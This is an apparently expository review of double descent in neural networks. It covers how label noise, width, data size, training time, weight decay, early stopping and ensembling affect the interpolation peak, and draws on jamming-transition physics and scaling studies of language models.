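In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained five-layer CNNs much like Nakkiran's on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They used eight random starts at each of 13 widths from k = 1 to k = 64. With 20% label noise, the classification error of single networks still peaked near the interpolation threshold, and so did their cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily.

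They also replaced every training label with a random one, which leaves nothing to learn. The best possible prediction is then a 10% chance for each class, and its cross-entropy is 2.303. At k = 14, near the peak, the networks averaged 8.659. All of the excess is harm from fitting noise, since even the smallest network can output equal chances for all classes. Classification error can't show this peak, because every possible guess is wrong 90% of the time. (The peak vanished when they averaged the predictions of networks sampled with deliberately noisy training.)

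This experiment also shows that the threshold does not always lie near n times the number of classes. That rule would put it at 500,000 parameters, but a CNN of this design with k = 14 has only about 76,000, or 1.5 per image. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) similarly reports that a fully connected network on MNIST first fitted all of its training images with 2.8 parameters per image. The likely reason is that Belkin's networks had to match ten target numbers for every image, whereas a classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score. For classifiers, parameter count is therefore a poor predictor of the threshold, and measuring the training error is safer.

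In the same MNIST sweep, test accuracy was 89.7% at a width of 8 units, 95.4% at the threshold and 96.9% for the widest network. These figures show no peak in test error. The CNNs in that study did have a peak on CIFAR-10, at about 8 channels, after which accuracy rose to 72.0% at 4.15 million parameters. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) includes MNIST sweeps at several training set sizes. Once training error reached zero, test error fell steadily with width, and it fell faster with more training data.

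*The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) compared the hidden layers of networks trained with different amounts of label noise. It measured their similarity by how well the activity in one network predicts the activity in another. This similarity fell as test error rose toward the peak, then recovered during the second descent. In very wide networks, the hidden layers were nearly the same whether or not the labels were noisy. The final outputs, before their conversion to probabilities, still depended strongly on the noise, so the last step was still fitting the wrong labels.

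Taken together, the sweeps support the first meaning of "transient" well: with the data fixed, the extra error shrinks as the network gets wider.

### Bringing the peak back with more data

The second meaning also requires that a very wide network never return to the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues proposed a general rule for where the peak should appear, based on effective model complexity (EMC), the number of examples that a training procedure can fit. They count a training set as fitted if the average training error is at most a small tolerance ε, usually 0.1. They hypothesize that any change that raises the EMC will lower the test error if the EMC is well below or well above the actual number of examples, but may lower or raise it if the two are about equal.

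Older complexity measures can't predict where the peak occurs. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, for example, depends on which functions a model can represent, not on the labels or the length of training. But adding label noise moves the peak even when the architecture and the images stay the same.

The hypothesis is still imprecise. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose ε and no precise definition of "well below" or "well above". The hypothesis allows for a peak near the threshold but doesn't predict whether one will occur or how high it will be. Allerbo and Schön add that the EMC is often impossible to calculate in practice, especially for over-parameterised models.

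However, it clearly predicts that a large enough dataset would bring even a very wide network back to its threshold, as in the linear models, because the EMC of a finite network should be finite.

Nakkiran and colleagues varied the number of training examples. On a plot of test error against width, more data lowers the curve and moves the peak to the right. For a network just to the left of the new peak, the shift can cancel or outweigh the drop in error. They found a range of widths in which training five-layer CNNs on four times as many CIFAR-10 images didn't reduce the test error. With 20% label noise, a plot of error against both width and number of images showed a ridge of high error along the interpolation threshold. More data helped networks far from the ridge on either side.

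In the translation task, which compared transformers of various sizes, some medium-sized models had a higher test loss when trained on 18,000 German–English sentence pairs than when trained on 4,000. These models were large enough to be past the threshold for 4,000 pairs but were close to it for 18,000.

These results count against the second meaning, but none of the networks involved was extremely wide for its data. The random-label experiment suggests how much data a direct test would need. Its peak was at roughly 1.5 parameters per image, and a CNN with k = 64 has 1.56 million parameters. If the threshold grows in proportion to the dataset, that network would reach the peak again at about a million randomly labelled images, 20 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The experiments show that the threshold moves when the amount of data changes. It is reasonable to extrapolate that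 every finite network has such a threshold, but standard datasets are too small to test this on the widest networks.

### Peaks during training

Another way to look for the peak in wide networks is to track test error during training. Nakkiran and colleagues did this for ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. Test error fell throughout training for the smallest networks. It fell and then rose for medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the data by the end of training. For large networks, it fell, rose and fell again. The pattern appeared with three optimisers and three kinds of step-size schedule.

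This makes sense in terms of the EMC, which rises with longer training. A large network therefore starts below its threshold and crosses it partway through the run. On this reading, a wide network that ends training past the peak went through it earlier, and the second meaning of "transient" is false even when the dataset never changes.

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) give a different explanation in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*. They argue that different parts of a model learn at different speeds, and that each part has its own best time to stop training. A part that learns quickly may already be fitting noise while a slower part is still picking up signal. The total error can then fall, rise and fall again without any threshold.

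They show this for linear regression with far more examples than parameters. Suppose that one input has variance v and carries an amount s of the signal, and that gradient descent uses step size η for its weight. After t steps, this input contributes approximately

s(1 − ηv)^(2t) + (σ²/n)(1 − (1 − ηv)^t)²

to the error. The first term is signal not yet learned, which shrinks with time. The second is noise already fitted, which grows. Together they make a U-shaped curve, and the low point comes sooner when ηv is larger.

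Heckel and Yilmaz use an example with two inputs that have the same signal (s = 2.25) and step size (0.05). Their variances are 1 and 0.0225, so the second weight learns about 44 times more slowly. Under heavy noise (σ²/n = 2), the formula gives the following excess errors.

| Training step | Fast input | Slow input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 1.06 | 2.18 | 3.2 |
| 75 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 3.8 |
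| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.1 |

This is a clear double descent over time in a model with two parameters, which can't interpolate a large noisy dataset however long it trains. A larger step size for the slow weight removes the peak. If both weights learn at the speed of the fast one, both low points come at step 15, where the total error is about 2.1, lower than any total in the table.

Heckel and Yilmaz found that the same remedy worked in deep networks. In a five-layer CNN trained with 20% label noise, the convolutional layers learned faster than the final layer. In a ResNet, the later layers learned faster than the early ones. Adjusting the layers' step sizes eliminated the peak over training time in both networks and improved the best test error during training. They also found that the CNN's variance kept rising throughout training. If the network were passing through an interpolation peak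 like those seen in width sweeps, the variance should have risen and then fallen.

That last measurement is hard to reconcile with the EMC account. The table of Nakkiran's results also counts against it, since several settings with clean labels had a peak over width but none of them had one over time. If both peaks came from crossing the same threshold, we would expect them to appear together more often. Some networks may still cross a threshold during training with visible effects. But a temporary rise in test error during training is weak evidence that a wide network has returned to the interpolation peak, and the data sweeps provide better evidence.

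Newer work also describes the peak over time as a process with several stages. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), simple classifiers trained on a network's hidden layers identified the true classes more accurately than the network itself did, so the final step made poor use of what the hidden layers had learned. The quality of the hidden layers deteriorated first, and the noisy labels later dominated the updates to the final step. Without label noise, the peak and these warning signs disappeared. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) found that networks came to separate clean from wrongly labelled training examples internally, and it links the low error at the end of training to benign overfitting, in which fitting the noise does little harm.

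### A second peak that width can't move

Test error can peak twice as the number of training examples n increases. In *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020) found a peak where n equals the number of inputs d, which they call the linear peak, and another where n is about equal to the number of parameters p, which they call the nonlinear peak. They call the whole pattern triple descent. The nonlinear peak is the interpolation peak.

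Their explanation starts from the random features model, where p is the number of hidden units. Each unit's output can be split into a part that is linear in the inputs and a remainder that acts like independent noise. With only d inputs, the linear parts can vary in at most d directions, however many units there are. At n = d, the linear part alone would be at its interpolation threshold, with the near-zero singular values that make error blow up in linear regression. The remainder keeps the full model's singular values away from zero, much as a ridge penalty would, so the test error has a bump instead of diverging. At n = p, the remainder reaches its own threshold and no longer keeps the singular values away from zero.

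The linear peak, unlike the nonlinear one, comes entirely from label noise. It is easiest to see when the noise is strong and the units are nearly linear. Weight penalties and averaging over several networks reduce the nonlinear peak but have little effect on the linear one, which the units' non-linearity has already damped.

d'Ascoli and colleagues found both peaks in trained networks too. They used 196 random inputs, networks with three layers of weights, and label noise with five times the variance of the signal. The linear peak formed early in training and the nonlinear one much later, because gradient descent is slow to fit directions with small singular values. On CIFAR-10 the picture was less tidy. The inputs there vary much more in some directions than in others, and in place of a single linear peak there was a broad region of overfitting below n = d. The nonlinear peak moved to larger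 n as training went on, as the EMC account predicts.

Width can move only the nonlinear peak. In a random features model with 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, trained on very noisy labels, the test error peaks near 100 examples and again near 1,000 as the training set grows. With 10,000 hidden units, the nonlinear peak moves to 10,000 examples, and the first peak stays at 100. Like the first peak, the one that Ba and colleagues found in networks with trained hidden weights depends on the number of inputs and not on the width.

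A width sweep can easily miss the linear peak, because n and d are both fixed. If they are close, the error at every large width is higher than it would be with somewhat more data, but the curve still falls smoothly past the interpolation threshold. In the calculations of d'Ascoli and colleagues, the linear peak was still clearly visible with 100 times as many hidden units as inputs, even though the model was far past that threshold.

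## Is the interpolation threshold a phase transition?

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* lists the interpolation threshold as a phase transition point. Exact calculations support this for linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but for deep networks the review treats it as a useful analogy. The best evidence that it is more than an analogy comes from physicists who study how particles pack together. Their results suggest that a network's ability to fit its data changes abruptly at the threshold, and that the peak in test error is a side effect that is much easier to remove than the abrupt change.

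### Packed particles and training examples

Particles jam when they are packed so densely that they can no longer avoid touching. In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) describe jamming with soft particles that repel each other only when they overlap. The energy is half the sum of the squared overlaps. At low density, the particles can move apart until the energy is zero. Above a critical density, they get stuck with some overlaps, and the packing becomes solid.

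Training a network with a hinge loss is a similar problem. Suppose there are two classes, labeled y = ±1, and the sign of the network's output f(x) determines the predicted class. An example meets the margin if y·f(x) is at least 1, which is stricter than having the right sign. An example that misses the margin adds half the square of its shortfall, 1 − y·f(x), to the loss. Examples that meet the margin add nothing, like particles that don't touch. Training therefore must satisfy n constraints, one per example, by adjusting p parameters, and n/p plays the role of density.

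Counting these constraints gives a reason to expect a sudden change. If a network is slightly too small, training gets stuck at a tiny positive loss with u examples unsatisfied. Each unsatisfied example has a shortfall close to zero, which amounts to one equation in p unknowns, so u should be at most p.

But u can't be very small either. At a minimum of the loss, no small change in the parameters can lower it. Each unsatisfied example blocks movement in one direction, so together they block at most u directions. In the others, only the curvature of the network's output matters, and in ReLU networks this bends the loss downwards in about half of all directions. So if u were well below p/2, training could still lower the loss. The kinks in ReLU functions block another fifth to a quarter of the directions, which reduces the smallest possible u to about p/4.

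The number of unsatisfied constraints per parameter should therefore jump from at least 0.25 to zero at the threshold. Since u can't exceed n, the argument implies that a network with more than about 4n parameters can't get stuck at a positive loss, which would explain why wide networks fit their data reliably. The argument isn't a proof, because it assumes that the constraints are independent and that nearly every parameter affects the output, and it takes the figure of one half mainly from measurements.

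### The jump at the threshold

Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, using random points with random labels and MNIST digits labelled as odd or even. To find the threshold for a given training set, they started with a network wide enough to fit every example, then reduced its width until training could no longer satisfy all the constraints. In practice, they stopped when the number of unsatisfied examples exceeded a tenth of the number of parameters.

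To look for the jump, Spigler and colleagues fixed the network and varied the number of examples around the threshold, training for 10 million steps. One network had three hidden layers and 7,854 parameters, not counting redundant ones, and was trained on between about 22,000 and 26,000 random examples. Most of the roughly 130 runs fell into two groups. The network satisfied every constraint in 37 runs and left more than 3,100 unsatisfied, or over 0.4 per parameter, in 74. The other 19 runs ended in between. In 14 of those, one to four constraints remained unsatisfied. Spigler and colleagues attribute this to limited numerical precision and think the other five runs stopped too early.

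Such polarised results are good evidence of an abrupt transition. Geiger and colleagues also found that the numbers of examples just meeting or just missing the margin followed power laws near the threshold, as often happens at critical points in physics. But the exponents depended on the activation function, so they aren't universal.

For random labels, the threshold grew in proportion to n, at about one parameter for every three examples, and depth made little difference. For MNIST, it was lower and grew more slowly than n. Spigler and colleagues say it might even level off.

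If the network size needed to fit the data did level off as n grew, a network above that size could fit any amount of such data and would never return to its threshold. More data would then not bring back the peak for every finite network. This exception requires labels that follow a rule the network can represent. If a fixed share of the labels is random, the number of labels to memorise grows with n, and a finite network should eventually be unable to fit them all.

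### Why the outputs grow near the threshold

The width sweeps by Geiger and colleagues came with an explanation for the peak, which is that the function norm diverges at the threshold. Write p* for the number of parameters there. The argument has four steps:

1. Doubling all the outputs doubles every y·f(x). A margin of 1 at function norm 2 is therefore exactly as hard to reach as a margin of 0.5 at norm 1.
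2. Suppose that the norm had to stay at 1. A larger margin would then need a larger network. For a small margin m, assume that the number of parameters required is p* + Bm, where B is a constant.
3. A network with p parameters, slightly more than p*, can then reach a margin of (p − p*)/B at norm 1.
4. The hinge loss demands a margin of 1, so training has to enlarge the function by a factor of B/(p − p*). At that point the loss is zero and training stops.

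With p* = 1,000 and B = 500, for example, the norm would be 5 at 1,100 parameters and 50 at 1,010. The straight-line assumption in the second step is known to hold for the perceptron, a network with no hidden layers, but nobody has proved it for deep networks.

Geiger and colleagues checked the prediction on 10,000 MNIST images. The squared norm grew roughly as 1/(p − p*)², as predicted. However, they adjusted p* to make the data follow a power law, so the test is weaker than it looks. The norm also levelled off very close to the threshold because training had a time limit. It rose further when they trained for longer.

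The link between the norm and the test error is less certain. Multiplying every output by 50 changes no signs, so it can't cause misclassifications by itself. The test error more plausibly rises for the same reason the norm grows. The network's margin on its training examples is vanishingly small relative to the size of the function, so its decision boundary has to pass narrowly between them and may end up in odd places.

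Linear regression behaves differently in several ways. In the model with equally varying inputs, the squared function norm includes the variance σ²/(γ − 1), so the norm grows only as 1/√(p − n). The growth also requires label noise, while the margin argument doesn't mention noise at all. And the linear threshold is at p = n, whereas p* depends on the data. (Geiger and colleagues quote a much steeper law for the norm in linear networks, |p − n|⁻², which doesn't match this formula. The reciprocal of the smallest squared singular value does grow at that rate, but it is only one term in the sum that gives the variance.)

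With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the transition is even less clear. The loss keeps falling as outputs grow, even after every example is classified correctly, so training never quite finishes. Geiger and colleagues expect the norm to diverge at every size above p*, but only logarithmically slowly. A training run of ordinary length should still show a blurred peak near the threshold.

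### Flat directions in the loss

For squared loss, the curvature of the training loss is linked more directly to test error. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in particular directions of parameter space. When an eigenvalue is small, the loss is nearly flat in that direction, so a slight push moves the parameters a long way along it.

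Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, estimated how much the loss on a fresh example would fall if that example joined the training set. A network that interpolates has almost no loss on its training examples, so this fall is nearly the whole test loss. In their estimate, each direction contributes

(gradient of the fresh example's loss in that direction)² / ((n + 1) × eigenvalue)

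From this they derive a lower bound on the test loss that is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue.

That eigenvalue approaches zero at the threshold for the same reason as in linear regression. Near a perfect fit, the Hessian depends only on the gradient of each output with respect to the parameters. With K outputs, n examples and p parameters, these gradients form a Kn × p matrix that has the same role as the data matrix in linear regression. This matrix is closest to singular when p ≈ Kn.

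Singh and colleagues confirmed this in ReLU networks trained on MNIST1D, a compact but harder variant of MNIST. They had to use small networks because the computation needed to find every eigenvalue grows as p³. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue dropped towards zero where the test loss peaked, near p = Kn. With cross-entropy, the test loss peaked near p = n instead, and all the eigenvalues collapsed there.

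The bound predicts the peak's location better than its height. In linear regression with 1,000 examples, 1,100 inputs and σ² = 1, the variance is about 10, and the smallest singular value adds only about 0.4 to that total. The rest comes from many other fairly small singular values, which the bound leaves out. The proof that the bound diverges also needs assumptions about trained networks, including that training changes the smallest eigenvalue by no more than a constant factor.

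This mechanism doesn't carry over directly to the hinge loss. In *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020) show the eigenvalues of the main part of the Hessian for networks close to jamming. Many are exactly zero, and a gap separates these from the rest, so the smallest non-zero eigenvalue doesn't vanish. The difference comes from the number of constraints. With squared loss, every example remains a constraint, and there are as many constraints as parameters at the threshold, whereas with the hinge loss fewer constraints than parameters are active. Similarly, spheres jam with exactly as many contacts as degrees of freedom, while ellipses jam with fewer. Two networks can therefore have peaks at their thresholds for different reasons.

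### Losing the peak but keeping the threshold

The main qualification comes from the same group, Geiger and colleagues, who say that any departure from plain gradient descent stops the norm from diverging. Such departures include early stopping, stochastic gradients (computed on a random part of the data at each step) and weight decay (a ridge penalty).

In the norm argument, this is because training near the threshold reaches zero loss only by making the outputs enormous. Early stopping interrupts this growth, and weight decay penalizes it. In the curvature account, a ridge penalty λ replaces 1/eigenvalue with 1/(eigenvalue + λ), which cannot exceed 1/λ. Geiger and colleagues compare the randomness of stochastic gradients to temperature, which smooths out the singular behaviour of particles near jamming.

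Spigler and colleagues tested early stopping on MNIST training sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 images. The test error at the end of training peaked sharply at the threshold for each set, but the lowest test error reached during training had no peak. The two differed greatly only near the threshold, so stopping early helped little in much smaller or much wider networks.

Averaging, which flattened the error past the threshold in the earlier MNIST sweep, gives even clearer evidence that the peak is separate from the threshold. It doesn't change how each network is trained, so every network in the average still has to cross its threshold at the usual width. Yet Geiger and colleagues found that averaging removes the peak, both in lazy networks and in those that learn features.

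The threshold depends on how a network is trained as well as on its architecture. It moved to narrower networks when Geiger and colleagues trained the networks for longer, and it also shifted with the scale of the starting weights. They attribute the dependence on time to the slowdown typical near phase transitions, similar to what Krogh and Hertz found in the linear case. With fixed weight decay, the training loss never reaches zero, so the boundary between fitting and not fitting becomes blurred. But without weight decay, a smooth test error curve is not evidence that the boundary has disappeared.

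### Exact thresholds in networks that learn features

Near the threshold, the weights must move far to produce such large outputs. Geiger and colleagues conclude that networks there are never in the lazy regime, so random features models can't fully describe them. Two recent calculations cover networks that do learn features.

In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) study a network whose hidden units square a weighted sum of d inputs. A teacher network of the same kind supplies the labels. "Extensive width" means that the number of hidden units m grows in proportion to d. The output depends on the weights W only through the d × d matrix WWᵀ, which has about d²/2 independent entries, so the relevant number of training examples also scales as d². The derivation relies on unproven assumptions from statistical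 physics, but its predictions agree closely with simulated training.

With no label noise and a ridge penalty approaching zero, their formulas give these thresholds for 100 inputs and a teacher with 30 hidden units.

| Hidden units | Weights | Threshold (examples) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,000 | 2,550 |
| 40 | 4,000 | about 3,380 |
| 65 | 6,500 | 3,775 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,775 |

The threshold stops moving once the student's width reaches the average of d and the teacher's width, here 65 units. None of these thresholds has a peak, because the network has already recovered the teacher exactly by then. It can also keep fitting new examples, since their labels follow the same rule. Many different matrices fit the data below the threshold, but Martin and colleagues expect only one to fit above it. This is an established result when m is at least d.

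With label noise, the threshold is the largest number of examples that the network can fit exactly. As the training set grows, the test error peaks at this threshold if the noise is strong enough and the penalty is small. A larger penalty lowers the peak, and with weak noise Martin and colleagues found no peak. They can't yet say exactly how much noise is needed to produce one.

The noisy threshold also stops depending on width once there are as many hidden units as inputs (d), if not earlier. In this model, even an infinitely wide network returns to the peak at a finite number of examples, which contradicts the stronger reading of "transient". The threshold stops moving because, with squaring units, width beyond d adds weights but no new functions. ReLU networks have no such limit, so their thresholds can keep moving as they get wider.

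In *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025) find much the same behaviour in a simplified attention layer. Attention is the part of a transformer that determines how strongly each token (a piece of the input, such as a word) draws on the others. The layer's output also depends on its weights only through WWᵀ, and its threshold is again at a fixed value of n/d², which depends on the label noise, the target and the number of tokens T in each sequence. Each sequence supplies (T² + T − 2)/2 constraints, which is 2 for two tokens and 54 for ten, so the layer reaches its threshold with 1/27 as many ten-token sequences as two-token ones.

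As the number of sequences grows, the test error has a lopsided peak around this threshold if there is little weight decay, but falls steadily if there is more. Boncoraglio and colleagues find that the test error stops depending on width above a certain width, which can be less than d. Widening such a layer further would therefore not shrink or move the peak.

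## Why do most models in practice show no peak?

Most people who train models never see an interpolation peak, and width is only one possible reason. Penalizing large weights, stopping training early, or averaging several models can each remove the peak without changing the width. Many large language models are trained on each piece of text only about once, so they never reach the interpolation threshold. A smooth error curve in a wide model is therefore weak evidence that width made the peak fade.

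### Ridge penalties

*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) studies linear regression with a ridge penalty of strength λ. It proves that with the best λ, more data never raises the expected test error, provided that the inputs are Gaussian and vary equally in every direction. The peak in a data sweep therefore disappears. The theorem holds for any true weights and for every finite n and p.

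The penalty acts separately on each direction in the data. Without it, noise adds σ²/s² to the error in a direction with singular value s. With the best penalty, λ = pσ²/r², the error in that direction, including bias, is σ²/(s² + λ). If p = 1,000, r² = 10 and σ² = 1, the best λ is 100. A direction with s = 0.1 then adds 100 to the error without the penalty but only about 0.01 with it. Predicting zero in that direction would give about the same error, so the penalty effectively removes the direction from the fit.

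The rest of the proof is short. An extra training example can't make any singular value smaller, and σ²/(s² + λ) falls as s grows, so the total can't rise. For large systems, the formula gives these excess risks in the same example:

| Training examples | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 900 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | Infinite | 2.7 |
| 1,100 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.84 |

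The penalty makes a large difference near the threshold and little elsewhere. The data matrix is still nearly singular at n = 1,000, but the penalised model no longer fits the labels exactly. The choice of λ doesn't have to be precise. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the error also falls steadily with more data for any λ above the best value.

The result doesn't hold for all data. In their counterexample, each training example involves only one of two inputs. The first appears 98% of the time and has a clean label, while the second has an extremely noisy one. The best expected error rises slightly, from below 8.157 with one example to above 8.179 with two. The same penalty applies to both inputs, so it can't be weak for the clean one and strong for the noisy one. For Gaussian inputs with unequal variances, they conjecture that more data never hurts, but haven't proved it.

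They also proved a version for model size, in which λ is tuned at each size. They tested the idea on five-layer CNNs trained for a million steps on CIFAR-100 without added label noise. With little or no weight decay, the error rose to a peak and then fell as width increased. With the best weight decay for each width, the peak was largely gone. No single weight decay value was best at every width, so a sweep over widths with one standard value can still show a peak.

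### Training that ends too soon

Nakkiran and colleagues left open why large networks often improve steadily with more data even when nobody has chosen the penalty carefully. Incomplete training is probably part of the reason.

The directions with small singular values cause the peak, and gradient descent fits them last. In linear regression, let T be the number of steps times the step size, with the loss scaled so that training fits a direction with singular value s at rate s². By time T, training has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−s²T) of the noise in that direction. The table is for a direction with s = 0.1, again with σ² = 1.

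| Training time T | Share of noise fitted | Error added by noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 63% | 40 |
| 1,000 | Nearly all | 100 |

The model almost completely fits a direction with s = 10 by T = 0.1. Stopping at T = 10 therefore keeps what the model has learned from the well-measured directions and avoids most of the error that fitting the poorly measured ones would add. This is why early stopping removed the peak in Spigler and colleagues' MNIST experiments.

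Leaving such a direction unfitted barely raises the training loss. Noise in one unfitted direction adds only about σ²/n to the average squared training error, which is a thousandth of the noise variance with 1,000 examples. A model can therefore have a low training loss long before its test error reaches the full height of the peak.

Liu and Flanigan (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, showed that the peak can disappear even without deliberate early stopping. They trained random features models on MNIST for 1,000 epochs without a weight penalty. The peak disappeared when the step size was small or shrank quickly. It also disappeared when each update used 256 or more images, which reduces the number of updates. For models with more than three times as many parameters as examples, a smaller step size made almost no difference to the test error.

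Shrinking the features or leaving them unnormalised also removed the peak. Both changes increased the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value at the threshold, which slowed gradient descent. As a result, 1,000 epochs were too few to fit the directions with small singular values, which cause the peak. When Liu and Flanigan trained ten times longer, the peak returned in every case. When they solved for the weights directly instead of using gradient descent, the error near the threshold approached that of random guessing.

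They conclude that double descent occurs "if and only if" the optimiser can find a sufficiently low-loss minimum. Their experiments support the "only if" part well, but the "if" part is too strong, because linear regression without label noise has no peak, however low its training loss. Still, their results make it clear why practitioners rarely see the peak. Recovering it usually took 200 to 400 times more training after the models had stopped making mistakes on the training set, and few people would train a large model for that long.

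### Averaging over many networks

Penalties and early stopping prevent a model from fitting noise exactly. Geiger and colleagues found that averaging can remove the peak even when every network in the average fits the noise. Cheng and Spiegel tested a Bayesian form of averaging on CIFAR-10.

A Bayesian predictor averages the predictions of all possible settings of the weights, weighting each by how well it fits the data and by a prior, a distribution over weights chosen in advance. Nobody can calculate this average exactly for a CNN, so Cheng and Spiegel approximated it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). This method adds random noise to every training step, so the weights keep moving among plausible settings instead of settling on one.

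For each width, they ran eight SGLD chains of 200,000 steps and discarded the first half of each. They then saved the network's class probabilities ten times per chain and averaged all 80 sets. They compared this average with the eight single networks per width from the sweep described earlier, which used ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without weight decay.

With 20% random labels, the SGLD average had no pronounced peak in cross-entropy, unlike the single networks. With fully random labels, its test loss at width k = 14 was 2.303 nats (units of cross-entropy with natural logarithms), compared with 8.659 for the single networks. The SGLD average therefore matched the loss of the best possible prediction, which gives every class an equal chance.

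Overconfidence explains how single networks can do so badly. A network that gives 99.9% to one class and splits the rest evenly has an average loss of about 8.2 nats on random labels. If ten such networks each favour a different class, their average gives every class 10%, and the loss drops to 2.303. The loss of the averaged probabilities can never be higher than the average loss of the individual networks, so some improvement is guaranteed, but in the experiment the improvement was large near the threshold and removed almost all of the excess loss.

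Cheng and Spiegel also derived an upper bound on the excess test loss of a single fitted network. It is the sum of four terms:

- **Approximation and shift:** the change in the fitted network's excess loss when the closest data source that the network can represent replaces the real one.
- **Batch regret:** the smallest worst-case excess loss that any predictor can guarantee without knowing which representable source produced the data.
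- **Prior cost:** the additional worst-case loss due to the choice of prior.
- **Fitted-versus-Bayes gap:** the largest difference, over all representable sources, between the excess losses of the fitted network and the Bayesian average.

Batch regret can't fall as models grow if each larger model can represent everything a smaller one can, so it can't produce the second descent. Fully random labels remove the first term, because a network can represent this data source exactly by setting its last layer to zero. With perfect sampling, the expected difference in loss between single networks and the SGLD average would be a lower bound on the last term. The measured difference at k = 14 was 6.356 nats. In a small histogram model, where Cheng and Spiegel could calculate the terms exactly, the last term peaked while the batch regret kept rising with model size.

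This is good evidence that the fitted-versus-Bayes gap is large near the threshold, but the bound doesn't show that the gap causes the peak. The four terms may add up to far more than the actual loss, and Cheng and Spiegel didn't measure batch regret, prior cost or the worst-case gap for the CNNs. The bound also doesn't include a formula for how the gap changes with width, so it can't explain why the error falls again in wider networks.

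The random-label experiment is more persuasive on its own. The average of the SGLD networks reached the lowest possible loss, so all of the excess loss came from using single SGD networks instead. However, SGLD also adds a prior and extra noise, and either the prior or the noise could keep the networks from fitting the random labels as closely.

A control experiment that averaged ordinary SGD networks helps to separate these effects. With 20% random labels, averaging 32 or 64 networks was enough to remove the peak in classification error, which fell steadily with width. With fully random labels, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak in cross-entropy but did not remove it. Removing it may require more networks, or the prior and noise may matter too. The SGLD chains also may not have converged, since longer chains and smaller steps still shifted the average's individual predictions, though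 they changed its loss by at most 0.019 nats.

### Language and vision models at scale

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that double descent matters little in practice because ordinary training already suppresses it, both through explicit penalties and through early stopping and stochastic gradients, which act as implicit penalties. They suggest this may explain why the peak generally doesn't appear in studies of how the performance of language models and vision transformers changes with scale. Their argument is plausible, but they infer the cause from the missing peak and don't test it.

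A simpler explanation applies to language models trained on each passage about once. The loss on a new passage, measured before the model updates its weights on it, is a test loss. If all the text is new, the recorded training loss therefore stays close to the test loss. The model doesn't train on a passage again to correct its remaining errors, as interpolation normally requires.

Text is also partly unpredictable, since many words can follow the same sentence. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the loss of its models would level off at 1.89 to 1.96 nats per token even with unlimited data and computing power. A model can reach a training loss near zero only by memorising which word happened to come next, which is equivalent to fitting label noise.

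A model may also show no peak because it has too few parameters for the amount of data it trains on. A common rule for making the best use of computing power is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 billion tokens for a billion-parameter model. Wilson notes that many large language models are not over-parameterised. Scaling studies of such models stay below the threshold, so their smooth curves can't show whether the peak fades beyond it.

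This explanation is less convincing for vision models, which often train on the same images many times. Wilson shows double descent in the cross-entropy of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, so repeated images can produce a peak in a fairly standard architecture. For large vision transformers, penalties and data augmentation are more likely reasons why there is no peak.

### What happens when the text is repeated

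The supply of good text grows much more slowly than computing power, so developers increasingly train on the same text several times. This repetition makes interpolation possible. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tested how repetition affects larger models.

Kim and colleagues trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same 200 million tokens, tuning the number of epochs and the step size for each model. With the standard weight decay of 0.1, the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. When they tuned weight decay as well, the loss fell with every increase in size. The best value was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the standard setting, for the two largest. When they used 0.8 for every size, the loss didn't fall steadily as the models grew. This agrees with the ridge results, where the penalty also has to be tuned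 to the model.

The rise under standard weight decay could be the ascending side of an interpolation peak, but the evidence is weak. The sweep ended at 1.4 billion parameters, before any second descent, and tuning the number of epochs had limited the largest models to four passes through the data. The largest model also had fewer layers than the next largest, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may have contributed to the rise.

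Their ensembles also suggest that averaging models has a different effect from making one model larger. From the four tuned models, they estimate that a single model's loss would approach 3.43 as its size grew without limit. Averaging just three 300-million-parameter models gave a lower loss. An extrapolation from four sizes is uncertain, but the averaged CNNs of Geiger and colleagues had a similar advantage, which isn't possible in the random features model.

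Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger sweep of about 24,000 training runs in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*. Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage rather than to predict the next one. For a fixed amount of text, the final validation loss (loss on held-out text) usually fell and then rose as the models grew. A minority of runs, all long, showed double descent. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), which covers training for up to 1,000 epochs, also reports that larger models overfit sooner and that more text delays overfitting.

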